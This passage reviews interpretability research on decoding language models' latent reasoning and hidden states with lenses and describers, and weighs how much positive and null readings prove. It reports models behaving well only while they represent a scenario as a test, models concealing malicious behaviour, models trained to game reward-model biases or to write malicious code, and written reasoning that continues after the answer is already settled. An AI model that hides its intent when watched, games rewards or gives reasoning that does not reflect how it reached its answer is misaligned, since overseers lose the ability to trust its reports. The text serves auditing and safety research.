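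The reported advantage of latent thoughts on these puzzles probably comes from training, because Coconut and CODI learn from worked solutions that ordinary models answering immediately had never seen. The researchers also used the same data to train each model to answer in three ways: immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent thoughts. On the puzzles, the accuracy of these models' immediate answers was within 0.4 percentage points of that of their latent ones. On school maths problems, latent thoughts improved accuracy by less than a point or lowered it in three of the four models, but raised it by 5.9 points in the fourth, CODI on GPT-2.

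Models trained only for latent reasoning did need some of their thoughts on the maths problems, so that is where the researchers tried to decode them. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes for a crossword puzzle and 5 for a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. A worked solution has three steps:

10 × 3 = 30

5 × 8 = 40

30 + 40 = 70

When Coconut on GPT-2 solved this problem, the tokens 30, 40 and 70 each ranked first at a different latent position, in that order. To check many problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that searches the top ten tokens at each position for a complete known solution, with every number appearing before any result computed from it.

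On correct answers, Coconut on GPT-2 showed the standard solution in 54% of cases and some valid solution in 65%. That figure rose to 93% if numbers from the question counted as found. The other three models mostly showed results, not the numbers used to compute them. They reached 65% to 71% with the question's numbers counted and only 8% to 17% without. Counting those numbers seems reasonable, since a model can read the 10 and the 3 in the question and doesn't need to copy them.

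As a baseline, the researchers looked for solutions to five other problems and found at least one of them 2% to 8% of the time. The gap is large, although this baseline is somewhat too easy to beat, because the question contains the starting numbers of its own solution but seldom those of another problem. When the models answered incorrectly, they showed a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time, usually alongside an incorrect one that ranked higher.

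A second program works without a known solution. It takes the top number at each latent position and lists the calculations that could have produced it. Then it changes a number in the question and checks whether that top number changes as it should. For example, if Carmen solves 5 crosswords instead of 3, the 30 should become 50. For Coconut on GPT-2, the program found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when one of three checks per step had to succeed, and for 67% when all three had to. It did so much less often for wrong answers.

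Because the checks change the question without directly changing the vectors, they show that what is decoded from the vectors follows the calculation, but not that the answer depends on it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge this and warn that the vectors may resemble words only because both methods learn from written solutions. Larger models don't necessarily make the steps clearer, since Coconut's share of verified solutions fell by up to 49 percentage points when they moved from GPT-2 to Llama.

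### Steps that vanish on longer problems

Maths word problems leave some doubt about which steps a model has to take. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, therefore trained CODI on an artificial task in which every intermediate value is known. Each step multiplies the current value by the next input and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50:

s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

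With the inputs 3, 4 and 7, the values are 3, then 13 (the bridge value), then 42, since 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, which is 42 modulo 50. The model was a small transformer with three layers and, again, six latent thoughts.

On problems with two steps, the logit lens showed the bridge value at all six latent positions, with an average probability between 36% and 71%. The last input wasn't readable at those positions. It went straight to the answer position, where the model combined it with the bridge value.

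Liang and Pan then corrupted the second input, which makes the bridge value wrong, and restored single hidden states from the correct run. Restoring the state at the marker that opens the latent thoughts brought accuracy back to 100% at the best layer. Recovery was around 80% and 70% at the first two latent thoughts and zero at the later ones, even though the bridge value was readable there too. Apparently, a correct copy late in the sequence can't override the wrong ones before it, so a readable value may have little effect on the answer.

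On problems with three steps, both intermediate values were readable. From four steps up, only the last one or two were readable, even on problems with 31 steps. Giving the model up to 20 latent thoughts didn't change this. Replacing 50 with a prime number such as 41 made even the late values unreadable.

The arithmetic helps to explain both null results. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 can give only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so most of the information about the earlier value is lost. In general, if x and the modulus m have a greatest common divisor d, then d different values lead to the same result:

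number of possible results = m / d

Of the inputs from 1 to 49, 29 share a factor with 50, so about 59% of steps lose some information. A model can therefore often get the answer from the last few inputs and partial information about the earlier ones. With a prime modulus, no step loses information, and the answer depends on every input.

The model may therefore never have fully worked out the missing early values at modulus 50, because it didn't need them. At modulus 41, accuracy also dropped sharply, so there was probably no successful computation for the lens to find. Liang and Pan saw the same pattern when they replaced the arithmetic with arbitrary lookup tables, some of which merged values while others kept them distinct.

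Which steps were readable also depended on how the model was trained. When the researchers removed both the training on written steps and the part of training that aligns the hidden states before the answer, the late values were no longer readable. When they removed only the alignment, the late values stayed readable.

In 2025, Lu and colleagues decoded a different design from CODI and Coconut, a *depth-recurrent* transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly before it outputs a token. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, the study looked for intermediate results rather than complete solutions, and only where the model was right. Liang and Pan cite it for inconsistent probe results. The clear steps in Carmen's problem and the two-step results on remainders may not be typical of such models.

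### Answers that come before the reasoning

When a model does write its reasoning, a lens can help to find out whether it already had the answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of problems in maths, logic, planning and science. They split each chain of thought into steps and used the logit lens after each one to measure the probability of the correct answer. Above 30%, they counted the model as committed. Then they checked whether the text had stated the answer by that point:

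agreement = share of steps at which "committed" and "stated" are both true or both false

Agreement averaged 61.9%. It varied much more between problem sets than between models, from over 90% on some sets to 4% for one model on planning puzzles.

An average of 61.9% is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a chain has ten steps and states the answer only in the last, a lens that never detected anything would still agree with the text on nine steps. The 30% threshold is also low for problems with few possible answers, where a guess could exceed it.

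Li and colleagues also sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The most common, at 58% of about 168,000 detections, were what they call *confabulated steps*, where the text and the lens disagree and the step barely changes the answer's probability. In one chain on a planning puzzle, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 assigned the right answer a probability above 80% from the first step, then wrote more than 30 further steps.

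Models got almost none of the same planning puzzles right when they had to answer immediately, but got over 94% right with a chain of thought. If the hidden states contained the answer after one step, we would expect better immediate answers, so the lens may have been tracking something less specific than the answer. It measures one token, and in one example that token was "ump", a fragment found in invented names such as "wumpus".

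The lens can also detect an answer late. On one maths problem, the model wrote an inequality that gives 16 as the minimum, while the lens still put the probability of 16 at zero. The probability jumped to 100% only in the next step, when the model wrote that the minimum value is 16. The lens had apparently detected that the model was about to state the answer, not that the model had found it.

#### Comparing two readouts

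To check the logit lens, Li and colleagues applied Patchscopes to 8,864 steps from three models and compared whether each method found the correct answer.

| Result | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods agree | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Only the logit lens finds the answer | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Only Patchscopes finds the answer | 24.4% | 23.8% |

They conclude that the logit lens is conservative, because it almost never finds an answer that Patchscopes misses. The table supports that, but it doesn't show how often both methods, or neither, found the answer. A lens that found nothing in the middle layers would also have 0.0% in the second row. Some of the extra answers from Patchscopes may come from its second run.

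Li and colleagues also say that their agreement scores are lower bounds, but this doesn't follow. A more sensitive readout would find the answer at more steps, which would raise agreement where the text has already stated the answer but lower it where the text hasn't. The tuned lens and the logit lens agreed on at least 99.2% of classifications, so the choice between them mattered little here.

#### Does the remaining text matter?

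The researchers tested whether the decoded answer affects the output by removing its direction from the hidden state. With d for that direction, scaled to length 1, they computed

h′ = h − α (h · d) d

and reported whichever strength α (1, 3, 5 or 10) changed the answer's probability most. At one layer of the 32-billion-parameter model, 55% of answers to the planning puzzles switched between right and wrong, while on hard science questions the effect was between 0% and 10%. The 55% comes from only 20 puzzles and is the highest of 48 such results. Only α = 1 removes the direction, and α = 10 reverses it at nine times its original size. Some of the outputs at high strength were just "ump" over and over, so part of the effect is damage.

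Changing the text gave clearer evidence. When Li and colleagues reworded steps classed only as confabulated, accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Rewording neighbouring or random steps reduced it more. When they instead cut the reasoning short and had the model answer, accuracy was 7.8 points higher after a cut at a confabulated step than after one at a random step. However, confabulated steps may come later on average, which would leave the model with more of its reasoning. Much of the text after the model appears to commit to an answer therefore seems to contribute little to that answer, even if the lens doesn't show exactly when the model commits.

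The type of mismatch can change with training. At 32 billion parameters, confabulated steps made up 58% of detections in Qwen2.5 and 37% in the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, while confident conflicts between the lens and the text rose from 7% to 29%. In one such conflict in Llama 3.1 8B, the lens showed a probability of at least 89% for the correct option, B, throughout, but the written calculation produced a speed that matched none of the options. The model may have reached the answer by another route, or it may just have been biased towards the letter B.

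Li and colleagues report that chains of thought help most where agreement is lowest, with a correlation of −0.42. The correlation is +0.09 when the planning puzzles are excluded, so there is little evidence of a general trade-off between how much the reasoning helps and how well it shows when the model found its answer.

### Unwritten suspicion and intent

Safety auditors often want to know whether a model suspects a test or intends to deceive. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports several such readings with the Jacobian lens. During alignment evaluations, the lens showed words like "fake", "fictional", "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic", including when Claude's output didn't express them. In another case, it showed that the model had recognised suspicious search results as a prompt injection, an attempt to hide instructions in the material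 it was reading.

A list of decoded words doesn't show what each word refers to. "Leverage" could be part of Claude's own plan or of its understanding of what a character in the scenario could do, and "fictional" could describe a story without implying that anyone is testing the model. Interventions can help resolve this ambiguity. When the researchers removed the representations related to recognising a test, Claude sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. This suggests that good behaviour in an evaluation can depend partly on the model representing the situation as unreal. A comparison with removing unrelated words is needed to rule out that the intervention simply disturbed the model.

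Lens readings are easier to check in models with a known fault. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to cater to the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. These words fit what the models had learned to do, but an auditor who didn't know about the training would have to pick them out from many others.

The researchers also tried to change such unwritten content through training. They taught a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but did not train its behaviour when it was uninterrupted. Its uninterrupted behaviour still improved, and words like "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. When they removed the representations of these words, most of the improvement disappeared.

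## What positive and null readings establish

An auditor who uses a lens during a safety evaluation wants to know whether a concept such as "fake" affects what the model does. The lens shows only whether the word is readable in a hidden state. The word may be readable or not, and the model may use the concept or not, so there are four possible cases.

| | Readable | Not readable |
|---|---|---|
| Used | "spider", when Claude gives the number of legs | the length of a line, when Claude decides where to break it |
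| Not used | "Spanish", when Claude continues a Spanish passage | the bridge entity, when a model takes a shortcut |

The reading tells researchers which column they are in, and they need other evidence to find the row.

### A passage's language and a line's length

The Spanish and line-length examples come from two experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The first used eight passages and gave Claude four tasks: continuing a passage, answering a question that depended on its language, naming the language, and saying whether the passage switched languages partway through. The name of the language was readable about equally often in all four tasks.

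Replacing the language's name with another language's name at the question tokens changed Claude's answer on essentially every trial where the answer named or depended on the language. For example, when asked for the currency used before the euro, Claude answered "Franc" instead of "Peseta". But its continuations stayed in Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the passage.

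Claude uses information about the language when it writes Spanish. That information must come from somewhere other than the readable name, so "readable but unused" describes the decoded word, not all of the model's information about the language. The swap also covered only the question, so Claude could still attend to the unaltered passage. A swap at every position would be a stronger test.

In the second experiment, Claude kept to the line width of eleven passages although no numbers appeared in the lens. When Claude had to state the line length of one passage, numbers appeared at twenty positions. They appeared at even more positions when it had to give only the first letter of that number, although it never output a number. Replacing the forties with sixties changed the stated length and changed the first letter from "F" to "S", but it didn't move the line breaks.

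The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence than they seem, because where the lens shows no numbers, there is probably very little of either number's direction to swap, and the swap does almost nothing. The result shows only that Claude doesn't use the number words' directions to track the length.

Grammar gave a similar result. When Claude predicted the next word of a passage, it supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens output. When Claude was asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions. A null reading during one task therefore doesn't show that the information would be unreadable during another.

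Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, repeated both experiments on three open models. Qwen3.6-27B is an ordinary transformer with 64 layers, while Ouro-2.6B runs 48 layers four times and Huginn-0125 runs a core of four layers sixteen times. They compared how often the language was readable when the task depended on it and when it didn't. The difference was 100 percentage points in Qwen, 38 in Huginn and 25 in Ouro, whereas Claude showed hardly any. Whether an unused word is readable therefore varies between models. On the line-length test, Ouro scored 1.00 and the other two scored 0.09, so the number may not become readable on request in every model.

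### Other explanations of a positive reading

A word can rank high in a lens for reasons that have nothing to do with an intermediate step.

| Explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The prompt brings the word to mind | Look for the word on prompts with the same theme that don't require it |
| The word is common, or the lens favours it everywhere | Subtract its average score on unrelated prompts |
| A second model that describes the state supplied the word | Give that model only the text, and test it on facts that only one of the two models knows |
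| Researchers searched many layers and positions | Choose them in advance, or run the same search for a wrong word |

Associations are hard to rule out because models recall more facts than they use. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model has no access to the later words, so it recalls basketball along with Chicago and other facts. The hidden state at "Jordan" would be the same if the rest of the sentence were about his city. A reading at that position therefore can't show which of these facts the model will use.

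A model can represent a word just because the prompt mentioned it. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, and "orange" ranked first at a range of layers in the middle of the word "crookedly". When the model was told to ignore a concept, the concept was readable less often than when it was told to focus on it, but more often than with no instruction, where the rate was about zero. Just mentioning the concept sometimes had almost as strong an effect as asking the model to focus on it. If a prompt mentions deception, finding "deception" in the lens is therefore weak evidence that the model is considering it.

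### Descriptions that draw on the describing model's knowledge

Patchscopes and some newer methods pass a hidden state to a second model, the *describer*, which puts it into words. The describer has its own knowledge, even when it is a copy of the model under study. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the descriptions come from the hidden state or from the describer's own knowledge. It compared Patchscopes with Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains the describer to answer questions about the hidden states of a whole prompt.

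One study began with six kinds of facts used in earlier evaluations, such as a country's currency. Its baseline was a model given the original text and the question but no hidden states.

| Model | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral 8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

Neither method beat the baseline on average, so a good score on these facts doesn't show that a method has read anything beyond the prompt. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from Llama's hidden states at layer 15. Answering from the reconstructed text worked about as well as LIT on most of the facts. A describer could therefore recover the prompt from the hidden states and then answer the question itself.

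In the next test, the researchers trained the target model on biographies of people who don't exist, with details such as each person's country and favourite food. In one version, these details fitted the stereotypes that the names suggest, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. In a second version, they shuffled the details among the people, and LIT's score fell to 3%. Its answers fitted the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was probably guessing from the names. In a third version, both the people and their details were made up, and both methods scored 0% on everything, although the target had learned the facts.

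Another experiment reversed the roles, so that the describer had information about the invented people and the target didn't. The target's hidden states could not have contained the answers, but LIT still got 12% to 45% right and Patchscopes 24% to 50%, depending on the kind of detail. Some of these correct answers may be due to chance, since each detail had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes produces one answer per insertion layer. But LIT produces only one answer in total, so chance is unlikely to explain its 45%.

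Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to decode the bridge entity John Lennon from early layers of Llama 2, but the model might have worked out the name from a description during the second run. In that case, the model can identify Lennon from that state but had not necessarily done so by that layer. Early recall is still plausible, because the Jacobian lens, which involves no second run, also found bridge entities in early layers of Gemma.

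In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) split the description into two stages. One model reconstructs the text behind a hidden state, and a second model answers questions about that text. They report that this recovers up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. It also makes a name easier to trace. If "Lennon" appears only in the final answer, the second model probably supplied it. If it is already in the reconstructed text, it may have come from the hidden state or from what the first model learned in training.

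Other developers train a describer by having another model rebuild the hidden state from the description. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) points out that this feedback centres on recovering individual states, and studies whether a richer signal would reward information that this feedback misses. A describer may also be biased toward one of the options in a question. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers asked a describer whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They put the options in both orders and averaged the results, in case the describer was biased toward the option it read last.

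### Other explanations of a null reading

When a reading is null, the model may still have represented the intermediate word at a position or layer that nobody checked, or in a form that the lens couldn't decode. A null reading therefore doesn't establish that the model took a shortcut and never represented the word, though researchers often want to draw that conclusion.

The first lens fitted to Ouro, a model that runs through its layers four times, missed meaningful words because it used the wrong coordinates. Wang and Reid had fitted a Jacobian lens that maps every hidden state to the model's last layer, as one would for an ordinary transformer. It showed only punctuation during the first three passes. When they fitted separate lenses that map to the end of each pass, meaningful words appeared from the second pass onward. With only the first lens, Ouro would have seemed to represent nothing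 nameable until its last pass.

A less sensitive lens can produce null readings even when its coordinates are roughly suitable. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for words that Minerva-7B represented but didn't output. In the upper-middle layers, the Jacobian lens found such words on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21, so the result for four prompts depended on the lens. During written reasoning, Patchscopes likewise found answers that the logit lens missed.

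The length of a name also matters, as with Tchaikovsky, because what a lens can show depends on which names and phrases are single tokens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that Qwen 3.6 27B has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens ranked high on ambiguous sentences, for example after an unexpected line break that suggested a poem. When the researchers steered against them, the model recognised puns and poems less often. The reviewer suspects that other models do something similar, but a lens can't show this if their vocabularies lack a token for the phrase. These results are preliminary, and the reviewer's team chose the prompts by hand.

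The model may also use a nonverbal format, like Claude's measure of line length or Qwen-3's representation of a rhyme sound. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the lens might likewise miss misaligned behaviour if training had reinforced it so strongly that it became automatic.

A swap can fail because the model can't do the task. In Huginn, the passage's language was readable in every case where the task depended on it, but the model answered none of the eight questions about a famous author correctly. Huginn got only 28% of two-hop questions right, and swapping the bridge entity worked in 6% of trials. If a model can't find the second fact, there is no correct answer for a swap to redirect, so the swap's failure is weak evidence about the lens.

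Wang and Reid argue that the Jacobian lens cannot detect content that isn't influencing the next token. When they asked their three models to think of an absent concept, it became no more readable than comparison words. However, their argument would apply to a Jacobian computed on the current prompt, whereas the lens averages over many other texts. A word the model isn't using should still be readable if the model represents it in the same direction as when it does use it. "Orange" was readable in Sonnet 4.5 while the model copied a sentence about a painting. Wang and Reid's three open models may not have followed the instruction.

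A milder limitation may be that the Jacobian lens misses information the model will need only much later. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) concludes from a mathematical analysis that the lens mainly predicts a few concepts a short distance ahead. The paper also proposes a modification that recovers more of the correct intermediate concepts.

Describers can produce null readings for particular subjects. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies *activation oracles*, describers trained to answer free-form questions about hidden states. It distinguishes what a hidden state represents from what the oracle can put into words, and describes fine-tuned oracles that fail on specific concepts. An oracle that describes most states well can therefore still miss the concept an auditor is looking for.

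### A failed replication on GPT-2

In an informal test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens almost everywhere. A self-described beginner posted the test on a forum, though they checked that the code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the Jacobian lens's map was set to leave hidden states unchanged.

The test used 60 prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked GPT-2's top prediction for the next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 layers in the medium-sized one, with a near tie at the other. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

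This result doesn't contradict the main claim made for the Jacobian lens. The lens predicts the next token poorly even on Sonnet 4.5, and the GPT-2 test didn't look for bridge entities. Testing for them would require two-hop questions that GPT-2 can answer, and there may be few of those. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less for another lens to correct.

But a second result from the same test is harder to dismiss. The author also had both lenses predict tokens one to five positions further ahead, which should favor the Jacobian lens because it averages over later positions. It did worse than the logit lens at every distance, and on the medium-sized model the gap was larger for more distant tokens. Fitting choices had a big effect on the Jacobian lens's scores. Leaving the first 32 tokens of each sequence out of the average improved its typical rank for the next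 token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but this was still far behind the logit lens.

The test also shows how token frequency can distort a score. Another forum user had suggested that readings partly reflect how common words are. The author found a correlation of 0.66 between a token's log frequency and a fixed bias that both lenses add to its score. Removing this bias made both lenses rank the correct token much lower, but the logit lens still did better than the other.

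In another variation, which kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian lens's map, the lens won at 7 of the 11 layers. However, its top token was always one of the same nine, all filler such as commas. Common tokens are often the right next token, so a lens can score well by ranking them high on every prompt.

Results on larger models are mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B in which the tests on multilingual prompts and typos succeeded, those on poetry and arithmetic failed, and bridge-entity swaps were weak. Yet Wang and Reid's bridge-entity swaps in the same model succeeded in 52% of cases, about the same as the 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The reviewer's lens used 25 prompts and theirs used 1,000, but the number of prompts barely affected Sonnet's results, so the difference may have more to do with the questions. The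 52% also doesn't show whether swapping the answer directly would have worked even better.

### How much a reading should change our minds

We can work out how strong a reading is as evidence if we know how often the lens finds a word when the model uses it and when it doesn't. As an invented example, suppose a model uses the bridge entity on 100 of 200 questions, and the lens finds it on 60% of those questions and 20% of the others.

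| | Model uses the bridge entity | Model doesn't use it | Share that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reading | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Null reading | 40 | 80 | 33% |

Before looking, we would give each question a 50% chance of involving the bridge entity. A positive reading raises this to 75%, and a null reading lowers it to 33%. The general rule is

odds after = odds before × P(reading | used) / P(reading | not used)

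The last factor is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for a positive reading and 0.4/0.8 = 1/2 for a null one.

Suppose a better lens finds the bridge entity in 90% of the cases where the model uses it, and still gives false positives in 20% of the cases where the model doesn't. Null readings then come from 10 questions where the model uses the bridge entity and 80 where it doesn't, so the chance that the model used it despite a null reading falls from 33% to 11%. The chance that the model used it given a positive reading rises only from 75% to 82%. Greater sensitivity therefore matters much more for interpreting null readings.

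Researchers can also make a lens more sensitive by accepting lower ranks or searching more positions, but this usually adds false positives. If the true-positive rate were 90% and the false-positive rate 50%, a null reading would lower the chance from 50% to 17%, but a positive reading would raise it to only 64%.

The starting probability matters just as much. If a model suspects a test in one of every hundred conversations, a positive reading with the original rates raises the probability that it suspects one from 1% to about 3%. Most positive readings would be false, even though the lens is three times as likely to show the word when the model suspects a test.

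The two Claude experiments are extreme cases of the same calculation. The language's name was about equally readable whether or not Claude used it, so finding "Spanish" would barely change the odds that Claude was using the name. The line length was never readable while Claude was breaking lines, so finding no numbers doesn't change the odds that Claude was using the length.

To estimate real error rates, researchers need cases with known answers. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) used models fine-tuned to know a secret word that never appeared in their outputs. They compared five ways of estimating how confident an oracle should be, with 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. Having the oracle score every candidate word was more accurate than the other methods on all four oracles and better separated right answers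 from wrong ones. But this method requires a list of candidates, which an auditor often can't provide, and error rates measured on secret words may not apply to bridge entities or hidden intentions.

### What a null result should report

A null result is more convincing if the same lens finds the word in a closely matched case. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to treat facts in a marked part of its prompt as true, then used the Jacobian lens to check whether the model still internally represented false ones as false. Words related to falsity appeared no more often for false facts than for true ones. When the original model, without this training, read the same generated text, those words appeared well above the baseline.

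The researchers fitted the lens only to the original model, so training could have changed how the model represents these words in a way that kept the lens from detecting them. This is less likely because, in a model trained to believe one particular false fact, the lens still detected words about falsity for other false facts. It therefore continued to work after at least that kind of training. The trained model might still represent its doubts in a form that the lens can't read, but the controls make the null result much more informative than it would be alone.

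Researchers should also report several lenses, preferably ones that fail for different reasons. With the invented rates, null readings from two lenses would lower the chance from 50% to 20% if their errors were independent. But the logit lens and the Jacobian lens gave nearly identical results on DeepSeek V3's filler tokens, so a second null reading there would add almost no evidence. A trained probe or a lens for whole names might add more.

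The search should cover all positions and layers, because a word may be readable only where the model first computes it. Running the same search on unrelated questions shows how often a search this wide finds a word by chance.

A causal test is still necessary, and it needs its own controls. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, intervening along the target word's direction corrected 11 of Minerva's answers, while intervening along a random direction or an unrelated word's direction corrected none. When Wang and Reid removed the direction of a concept named in the prompt, 61% to 72% of the models' correct answers stayed correct. All the correct answers stayed correct when they removed an unrelated word's direction instead.

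A specific effect can still have a mundane explanation. When Gurnee and colleagues removed representations related to recognising a test, Claude sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that the intervention may also have stopped Claude from writing words related to recognising a test, which would affect everything it wrote afterwards. The reviewer still expects part of the effect to be real.

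Causal tests can produce false nulls too. When Wang and Reid removed one concept's direction during Ouro's second pass, all 42 correct answers stayed the same. When they removed the ten directions that best described each hidden state, only 6 of the 42 did, while removing ten random words' directions left at least 87% of answers unchanged. Ouro's later passes can apparently restore one missing direction but not ten, so the first result doesn't show that the concept was unnecessary in the second pass. Researchers who report that an intervention had no effect should say how many directions it covered, and show that intervening on the same number changes the answer in a case where they know the model uses the word.
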